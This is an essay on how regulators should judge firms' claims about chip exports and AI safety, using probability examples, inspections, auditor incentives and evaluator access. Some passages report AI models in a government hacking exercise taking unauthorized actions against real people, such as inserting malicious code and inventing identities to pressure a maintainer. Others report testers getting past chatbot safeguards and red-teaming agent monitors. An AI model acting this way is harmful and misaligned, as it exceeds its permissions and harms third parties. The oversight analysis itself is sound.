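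Even this fails if the exporter wants the guess to be 100 or more below the truth, and its statements then carry no information. This is the case for an exporter that wants its license whatever has happened to the chips. The bare assurance had a ratio slightly above 1 only because the example allowed for some honesty or fear of being caught.

People are more honest and more trusting than this theory implies. *Do Liars Believe?* summarizes several laboratory studies in which senders conveyed more information than the theory predicts and receivers relied on it more than they should have. Officials can therefore expect some truth even in claims they can't check, but will probably overestimate how much.

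### Are people suspicious enough of silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested Milgrom's prediction in a laboratory. In their game, a sender privately sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher it is. Montero and Sheth borrowed these payoffs for a similar experiment in *Naivety about hidden information*, where a receiver got 110 points for an exact guess and 90 for being off by one.

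In theory, every sender with a number of 2 or higher reveals it, and a receiver who sees nothing guesses 1. Jin and colleagues found instead that senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when they saw no number. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, so they had good reason to hide a low number.

Farina and Leccese (2025) repeated the one-number game in *Hiding a Flaw?*. Senders disclosed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. If each number came up equally often, about 78% of the blanks hid a 1 or a 2. Receivers still guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if a blank gave no information about the number.

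The mistake is hard to correct. Montero and Sheth let pairs of receivers chat for up to 60 seconds before guessing, and in another version they described the numbers as restaurant hygiene ratings, but neither change made receivers more suspicious. The error did tend to disappear when Jin and colleagues told players the results of earlier rounds. Licensing officers rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them what a silent exporter was hiding. An agency could provide some by sending the results of later end-use checks to the officers who approved the sales.

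These were laboratory subjects guessing numbers, and a trained investigator may be warier. But experience doesn't guarantee that an official will be wary. The officials whom Cruise briefed in 2023 didn't ask what the car had done after it stopped.

Farina and Leccese also gave some senders two numbers, each of which they could show or hide. Disclosure of 1s and 2s doubled to 33.4% because senders expected a blank beside a visible number to look suspicious, but receivers were no more suspicious than before. This modestly supports using forms with separate boxes, since a firm that overestimates how suspicious an officer will be of a blank may disclose more bad news. The officer still needs a fixed rule for blanks, because people who rely on intuition seem to judge them too leniently.

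### Clean results chosen from several

A firm can also mislead by running several checks and reporting only the best result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a "naive belief" as what the listener would conclude if the disclosed tests were the only ones the speaker ran. This belief can be far from the correct one.

If 25 of the 1,250 servers are missing, a random sample of 50 will miss them all about 36% of the time. One honest sample that finds nothing missing should therefore lower the officer's estimate of the chance that they are missing from 20% to about 8%. But the officer could receive an identical page from an exporter who drew three separate samples and sent only the cleanest. At least one of the three would find nothing missing 73% of the time even if the servers were gone, so in that case the estimate should fall only to between 15% and 16%.

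Short forms make selective reporting easier. Milgrom showed that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller will offer the most favorable ones. An agency that sets a one-page limit should therefore decide for itself what the page must contain, including how many checks the firm started.

### Statements against interest

An admission can be strong evidence even if firms seldom make one. Suppose the exporter reports that 40 chips are missing, which the officer had thought 5% likely. An exporter with missing chips might admit it only 30% of the time, but one with none missing might report a loss 1% of the time, through a clerical error. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the officer's estimate rises from 5% to about 61%.

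The admission does not show that only 40 chips are missing. Hummel and colleagues found that a manager who cares only about the share price will disclose moderately bad news and withhold the worst. An exporter that has lost 400 chips may admit to 40 because the confession makes it look frank. The officer should treat the figure as a minimum and ask in writing whether it is the total. (When the manager's interests are close to the investors', the pattern reverses, and the manager discloses the worst news and keeps the moderately bad news quiet.)

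Some admissions also harm the speaker less than they seem to. Jensen Huang's admission of chip smuggling and Facebook's admission of negligence both came when a denial would probably have done more harm. A developer that warns about its model's hacking skills is also advertising them. The official should compare the admission with what else the speaker could have said. If every alternative was worse for the speaker, the admission was not really against the speaker's interest.

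### Specific and risky predictions

A claim deserves more weight if a false one would probably have been exposed by now or would be soon. The exporter might tell the officer, "Name any 20 servers and the customer will show you all of them on video this afternoon." If 25 servers are missing, the customer could still show all 20 about two-thirds of the time, so seeing them lowers the officer's estimate of the chance that 25 are missing only from 20% to about 14%. If the officer names 200 servers instead, the customer could show them all only about 1% of the time with 25 missing, so seeing them lowers the estimate to below 1%.

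Anthropic risked being proved wrong when it told officials that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as its own model, because the officials could have checked. A firm that says only "We take security seriously" does not take that risk.

The rule fails when the firm can arrange the outcome. With a week's notice, the cloud firm could borrow servers or swap serial plates. A developer that knows which prompts a tester will use can train its model on them. Correct predictions are also weak evidence if the firm makes many and later mentions only those that came true, so the officer should record each prediction on the day the firm makes it. A correct prediction about one thing, such as where the servers are, is no evidence about another, such as who rents them.

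### Track record

An officer should consider an exporter's past accuracy when judging how likely the firm is to lie, but it takes many checked statements to establish much. A firm that misleads officials in a quarter of its statements would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten independent checks in a row. Only checked statements should count, because unchecked ones are no evidence of whether the next one is true.

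A record of honesty also can't make up for a weak search. In the example with 100 servers, if a flawless record persuades the officer that this exporter never lies, the estimate falls only from 6% to about 3%, because the sample could still have missed the gap. The record hardly matters for the bare assurance, since an honest exporter that had not looked would still write that it had no evidence.

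A firm's good record is least reliable when the stakes change. The firm may describe small shipments accurately for years, when the truth costs it little, and then mislead an official about one worth $200 million. The official should therefore give most weight to past statements about similar facts, made when the truth would have cost the firm a similar amount. The record is also weak evidence of the honesty of new management, or of a foreign customer whose claims the firm is passing on.

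### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Nobody knows whether an exporter with missing chips would write its letter 85% of the time or 70%, and forensic scientists face the same objection to their own estimates. Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argued that no single number can be an objective or definitive measure of evidence. Using an example about glass, they showed that the answer can vary widely between assumptions that all fit the available data. They recommended examining a range of assumptions and reporting how far the results differ.

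The officer can do the same. In the table, an exporter with all its chips in place makes its statement 95% of the time. The rows vary how often it would make the same statement if 200 chips were gone, and the columns vary the officer's starting estimate.

| Chance of hearing the statement if chips are gone | Start at 10% | Start at 20% | Start at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assurance, 95% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
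| Bare assurance, 85% | 9% | 18% | 37% |
| Bare assurance, 70% | 8% | 16% | 33% |
| Proper search, 50% | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Proper search, 25% | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| Proper search, 10% | 1% | 3% | 7% |

The exact figures are uncertain, but even a mediocre search lowers the estimate more than a bare assurance does on its most generous reading, whatever the starting point. The officer doesn't need to settle on one figure if the decision would be the same across the whole plausible range. If the decision changes within that range, the officer knows which guess to investigate.

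Made-up numbers can still mislead by looking precise, and an officer who wants to approve a sale can choose numbers that allow it. Writing the numbers down before opening the exporter's letter makes this harder and lets a supervisor challenge a particular number instead of a general impression. Two officers may also find that they agree about the letter and disagree only about the starting estimate. If the letter offers only an assurance, without evidence, the result depends almost entirely on that estimate. The agency's records of past end-use checks on similar buyers will improve the estimate more than another letter from the exporter.

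## Checking with the regulator's own technical staff

In the invented example, the exporter reported that four servers at data center 2 were out of their racks in June and that the customer produced them the next day. A written report covers only the questions that somebody thought of beforehand, but a BIS engineer in the room could have asked where the servers had been overnight and compared their running hours with those of the machines beside them. The engineer could also have chosen which servers to look for, repeated any test whose result seemed too good, and noticed that a hall built for 250 servers was drawing enough power for only 200.

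Engineers are expensive, so an agency has to decide which checks to do itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the harm to outsiders could be great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was costly. The paper recommends that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals, and leave most audits of management and security to private firms under public oversight. It does not measure which division of work catches more problems.

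### Drawing 150 chips

After reading the exporter's unsupported assurance, the licensing officer thought there was an 18% chance that 200 of the 10,000 chips were missing. BIS now sends an engineer, who picks 150 chips at random from the delivery records and looks for each one. If 200 are missing, each chip picked has about a 98% chance of being there. The chance that all 150 are there is a little under 5%, so the engineer would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

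Of 1,000 exporters in this position, 180 would have missing chips, and only eight or nine of those would pass the inspection. The other 820 would all pass, so a clean result cuts the officer's estimate of the chance that chips are missing from 18% to about 1%.

The inspection is much weaker against small losses, as the table shows.

| Chips missing | Chance of finding a gap with 50 draws | With 150 draws | With 500 draws |
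|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 200 | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The engineer has to draw chips one at a time from the full list. Thieves would probably take whole servers, and at eight chips per server, 200 missing chips would fill only 25 of the 1,250 servers. If the engineer picked 19 servers and counted all 152 chips inside them, the sample would include at least one of those 25 only about 32% of the time. Drawn individually, 150 chips would be spread over about 140 servers, or 28 at each data center, which means more walking but a far better chance of finding missing chips.

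If the customer chooses the chips, the inspection may be worthless. A customer that has lost 200 chips still has 9,800, and it can show the engineer any 150 of them. The customer would pass every time whether or not chips were missing, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the officer's estimate stays at 18%. The engineer should therefore keep the list of serial numbers private until the inspection starts.

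### What a visit can miss

The 95% figure assumes the engineer can get into all five data centers. BIS has no right to enter a building in another country, so it needs the host government to agree, as Singapore did when its officers joined the Megaspeed inspection in 2025. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which restricts exports to the buyer. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List. This gives the buyer a reason to press its government for access.

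The calculation also assumes that the engineer can recognize the right chip. A dishonest customer can sell a server and attach its serial plate to a cheaper one. The engineer can guard against this by reading the identity stored in the chip and running a short computation that a weaker chip could not finish in time.

Finally, a visit shows only where the chips were on one day. If one engineer takes a week to visit all five sites, the customer can truck servers from the first site to the last and show them twice. BIS could prevent this by sending five teams on the same morning, if it had that many. The customer could still move the chips a month later. A second, unannounced visit would make that riskier for the customer, as would a remote check that can run every day.

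### Chip location checks

A chip's quick reply to a message can help prove roughly where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets the reply four milliseconds later, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A reply from a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer.

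This works only if the answer comes from the chip itself, so each chip needs a secret key that its owner can't copy. Someone who extracted the key could answer from an ordinary computer in Singapore while the chip was running in Shenzhen.

Nvidia already has a similar system, Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from communication delays and from data that the servers send about themselves. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center chips. The Commerce Department approved several times as many for Chinese companies alone in the six months to May 2026, so most advanced chips are probably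 outside the system. A smuggler could also avoid the requirement by buying through a front company that does not call itself a cloud provider.

Nvidia describes the system as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. That leaves BIS dependent on two interested parties, since Nvidia wrote the software and the customer runs the servers. BIS could reduce this dependence by running its own trusted computers in several countries and sending the questions itself.

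Even a perfect system would produce false alarms. If 2% of chips are switched off for repairs on an ordinary day, 200 of the exporter's 10,000 would fail to respond even though none had been moved. An engineer could look for those 200 chips first. If the same chips fail to respond for weeks, the case for a visit is strong. Location checks used this way make inspections more efficient, but they can't replace them. They also don't show who is renting the chips from abroad.

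### How Boeing's software got past the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had engineers, test pilots and legal access to Boeing's records, and still misunderstood MCAS, a critical part of the 737 MAX. MCAS was software that pushed the airplane's nose down in certain conditions without the pilot's command. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered it repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

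Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a system that would act only in rare high-speed maneuvers and move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it had given the FAA still contained the old figure. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA office that decides on pilot training to leave MCAS out of the manuals, and the office agreed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the office about the low-speed change. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot in 2022.

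Boeing had disclosed the change to other FAA staff, who judged the airplane's airworthiness, but a different office made its decision without that information. A single engineer responsible for all of MCAS might have noticed that the information was missing.

Delegation made an effective check by the FAA's own staff less likely. American law lets the FAA authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, until after the plane's first crash. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make the authorized employees independent enough. The House transportation committee later obtained a Boeing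 survey from November 2016 in which 39% of those who replied reported possible undue pressure.

The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. FAA staff with access to a simulator could have discovered the problem by testing ordinary airline pilots in it.

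In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA must review a novel critical system before delegating decisions about it, and must approve each company employee who acts on the FAA's behalf. The act also bars companies from interfering with these employees and authorizes money to hire more FAA specialists.

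The reform concentrated on design, but Boeing's next major failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied on paperwork audits when it needed more inspections.

### Staff and budgets

AI agencies are much smaller than the FAA. BIS has 299 enforcement positions and an enforcement budget of $122 million. In July 2026 its head asked Congress for 669 positions and $301 million. According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the increase would raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

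Figures for 2025 were lower. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) put the number of export control officers abroad at 11, and Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put it at 12. BIS may have hired quickly, or Kessler may have included officials the others left out. In an undated appeal for more funding, the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* said that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If that is still true, BIS could not inspect the exporter's five data centers in one morning without flying people in.

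Congress seems willing to spend more. BIS asked for $450 million in total for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarizes a bill that would provide $414.2 million. But GAO found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and works out its needs a year at a time. BIS may therefore hire investigators in response to one scandal and then lack the chip engineers it needs to handle another.

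CAISSI, the American testing center formerly called CAISI, has a small budget. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put it at $11 million, with $28 million requested for fiscal 2027. The extra money would pay for more testing of commercial models for hacking, chemical and biological risks, and for analysis of Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a much larger budget, had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and is probably the strongest government team in the field. But its engineers can't test the new models that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly withholding.

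The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has the legal powers but is short of technical staff. The AI Act lets it demand access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but many were lawyers and policy officials, and that year it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help. Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough approximation, that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. None of the three testing bodies appears to be close to the upper end of that estimate.

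### Two government tests in 2026

A small team can still learn a lot about a product that is already on sale. In the spring of 2026, GAO staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan a damaging attack. Safeguards reacted each time, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the staff got around them with common techniques. Each test took less than 12 hours. The information was not new, and GAO consulted experts to confirm that it was feasible.

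One success is enough to disprove a claim that a chatbot's safeguards reliably block such requests. It doesn't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO didn't give the four chatbots the same task. The method's great advantage is that GAO didn't need the companies' permission and they had no chance to prepare. But GAO can't use it to test models that a company uses only internally.

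Government testers can also make serious mistakes, as AISI did a few months later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, the models took unauthorized action against real people or organizations; nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

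AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out what the models could do at their most capable. It admits that it accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough. It had also misconfigured some runs, which led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules when it was not. Nobody was watching the exercise with dedicated monitoring tools. The activity began on July 25, and AISI discovered it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

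AISI's statement that it found no real-world harm is self-serving, but AISI has asked METR for an independent review. AISI also found the problem in three days, while Anthropic took months to find its own break-ins.

The mistake also delayed AISI's testing. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing only around October 1, after adding tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a new approach to designing tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A regulator should hold its own testers to that rule before it fines a company for breaking it. It can start by having them complete the same form as a developer, with the date of the last connection check and the name of the person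 watching the logs.

### Resident inspectors and extra visits

An agency can station inspectors at a company or send them from time to time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and every plant now has at least two. A resident inspector learns what a normal day looks like and can walk into a control room unannounced. Inspectors who visit periodically see what the company has prepared for them, but they cost less and can compare one company with another.

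Resident inspectors can also miss things, because even someone who is on site every day depends on the company for information about anything that is hard to reach. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The damage had built up over years while NRC inspectors worked at the site. The plant's operator had misled the agency about how well it had inspected the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

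Inspectors at an AI developer could miss a problem recorded in a log that nobody opens. Permission to search records therefore matters more than a desk in the building, since inspectors can read network logs from a government office if the law allows it. Bank supervision is a closer model than nuclear inspection. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups, while British supervisors mostly worked from their own offices. Assigning 15 inspectors to each of five frontier developers would take 75 specialists, whom a government could afford but might struggle to recruit. Unlike a yearly visitor, a dedicated team could track a model that changes daily after its assessment. The team should go to the site to examine anything too dangerous to copy, such as the model itself.

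More inspections don't always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment with about 960 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group. Inspectors found more violations in that group, but the factories complied only slightly better. The regulator usually reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra inspections mostly found factories with smaller violations.

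The researchers estimated that visits to factories the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. Officials apparently had a good idea of where the worst offenders were. This suggests that BIS should choose which exporters to visit mainly from tips and suspicious orders, and that its engineer should then choose at random which chips to check. BIS should also visit a few exporters nobody suspects, because otherwise it will never learn what its tips are missing. The comparison is imperfect, since a missing server differs from factory pollution and BIS can refuse the next license without first winning a penalty case. But if BIS tends to approve the sale whatever the engineer finds, doubling the visits will achieve little.

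### Pay and capture

Regulators have to compete with AI developers for people who can inspect a frontier model, because the same people can get jobs building one. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for the industry. American bank regulators can pay more than other agencies and cover their costs with fees on the banks. An AI regulator could do the same, provided the law sets the fee so that a company can't threaten to withhold it.

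Higher pay also reduces the temptation to please a future employer. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But in 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the US securities regulator to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. A ban on ever working in the industry would therefore drive away good recruits for an uncertain gain. A narrower rule is better, such as the two-year ban on representing a manufacturer before the FAA, which the 2020 aviation act extended to certification engineers.

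Inspectors can also come to see things as the company does even if they don't hope to work there. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks, and one interviewee had seen this happen within three weeks of starting work. Resident inspectors are more exposed to this than visiting ones, so the NRC generally moves them after seven years at a site. Because AI companies change so fast, two or three years might be a better limit for their inspectors, although each move loses some knowledge of how the company works.

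An agency can also have a second team ask every developer the same question in the same month, such as how it confirmed that its test machines were offline. An inspector who has grown used to one company's poor answer will then see it beside four others. Finally, staff should log every approach from a company, with the date and the name of whoever approved any meeting. Such a log would probably have settled much of the dispute over Nvidia's contact with the Megaspeed investigators.

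## Using outside auditors without letting the firm control them

An agency with too few engineers can rely on an outside auditor, a body independent of both the firm and the regulator that examines non-public information and reports on the firm's claims. The best evidence on when to believe such reports comes from a trial of private pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often reported false results when the factories chose and paid them, and did so much less when the factories no longer controlled their selection and pay.

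### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times and measure air and water pollution. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

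Yet factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an average audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least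 accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The new rules cut false passes by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the change. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the factories under the new rules, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

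The trial tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can offer the auditor a bribe that outweighs a higher fee. Repeat measurements do little if auditors can still win customers by being known as lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the second-year bonuses helped on their own.

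### How far the result applies to AI

In the invented example, suppose the exporter hires an auditor to look for 150 randomly chosen chips, the same check that the BIS engineer made. The licensing officer again starts with an 18% estimate that 200 of the 10,000 chips are missing. A clean report from an honest auditor would cut this to about 1%. But if the auditor wants to keep the exporter's business and hides bad findings half the time, a clean report would cut it only to about 10%. Looking for 500 chips would hardly help, because the auditor would almost always discover that chips were missing but still hide it half the time.

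The Gujarat reforms would suit chip exports well, because a second team can recount servers, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings, and BIS can refuse a license. If BIS repeated one audit in five at random, an auditor that had falsified five reports would have about a two-in-three chance of having at least one rechecked.

These measures would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. The Gujarat trial began with 42 audit firms, but only a few organizations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, so a random draw might choose between two or three. Two teams that measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings, but a model may change in that time. A second team would therefore need a saved copy of the model and the first team's exact settings. Gujarat's regulator also punished factories for high pollution readings. Without similar powers, an AI agency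 might get more honest reports but no improvement in safety at the laboratories.

Even after the reforms, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly just for that day. A developer that knows when its auditors are coming can also improve its practices just for the visit, which is a reason to give auditors standing permission to read its logs.

The conflict of interest also arises outside India. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

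### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can describe anything from a week of testing a chatbot to a search of a company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits. It defines an audit as a check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The example claims in the last column of the table are not from the paper.

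| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 | A claim it could probably settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides about a particular system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline | This version of the model refused these requests |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers | Staff reviewed the alerts from hacking tests as company policy required |
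| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible | No internal model reached an outside system this year |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | The company is not hiding a stronger model |

The paper says that access should grow with the level and can include the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor checking the first claim in the table needs the model and its settings. Checking the second requires alert logs, the written policy and a chance to question the people on duty. For the third, the auditor must also confirm that the logs are complete, perhaps by recording network traffic on equipment that the company can't alter. The fourth would probably require an account of all the company's computing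 power, since the company must have trained any hidden model somewhere.

Companies worry that giving auditors such access will expose their secrets. The paper suggests letting only some of the auditors read the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI model summarize it for the auditors.

Each finding should also list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they stop holding. For example, an audit of the exporter's chips might lapse when the cloud firm closes a data center, and an audit of a model might lapse when the developer gives the model new tools.

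Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate models or could sell audits, including METR and the testing company UL Solutions, so they would benefit if governments required audits. Their admission that nobody can yet perform the top two levels is more credible because it goes against that interest. An official should therefore assume that no audit of a frontier developer has ruled out deliberate deception.

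### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The most ambitious arrangement so far began in 2026, when Anthropic let METR evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams do.

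METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can make METR redact material in predefined categories of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That is right about METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can still keep some of the evidence for them from being published.

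METR began working at Anthropic on August 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the work of two and a half full-time employees there for about eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

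In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It also published results that weakened its main estimate, which fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

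For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This right is broader than the predefined categories announced in October, perhaps because the work began under an earlier agreement. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company with this right could remove almost all the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since rivals would like to know what speeds up Anthropic's research, but outsiders can't tell whether it accounts for every redaction.

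METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. An agency could avoid this problem by requiring access to the unredacted version.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report exposed a vagueness in the public version that outsiders could not have noticed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a best estimate slightly under two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR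 calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate on the central estimate, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it said the models had plausibly crossed.

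### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed evaluators such as METR. SE Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. As evidence of the closeness, SE Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

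METR's record is better than this criticism implies. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found part of an earlier Anthropic risk report inadequately supported, then an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents. The first was at Anthropic in March, and the second, with a colleague from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

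The point about revocable access is stronger. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it does need access, which a company can withdraw as easily as a Gujarat factory could change auditors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many claims and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

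*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, from backlist, describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. Each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control.

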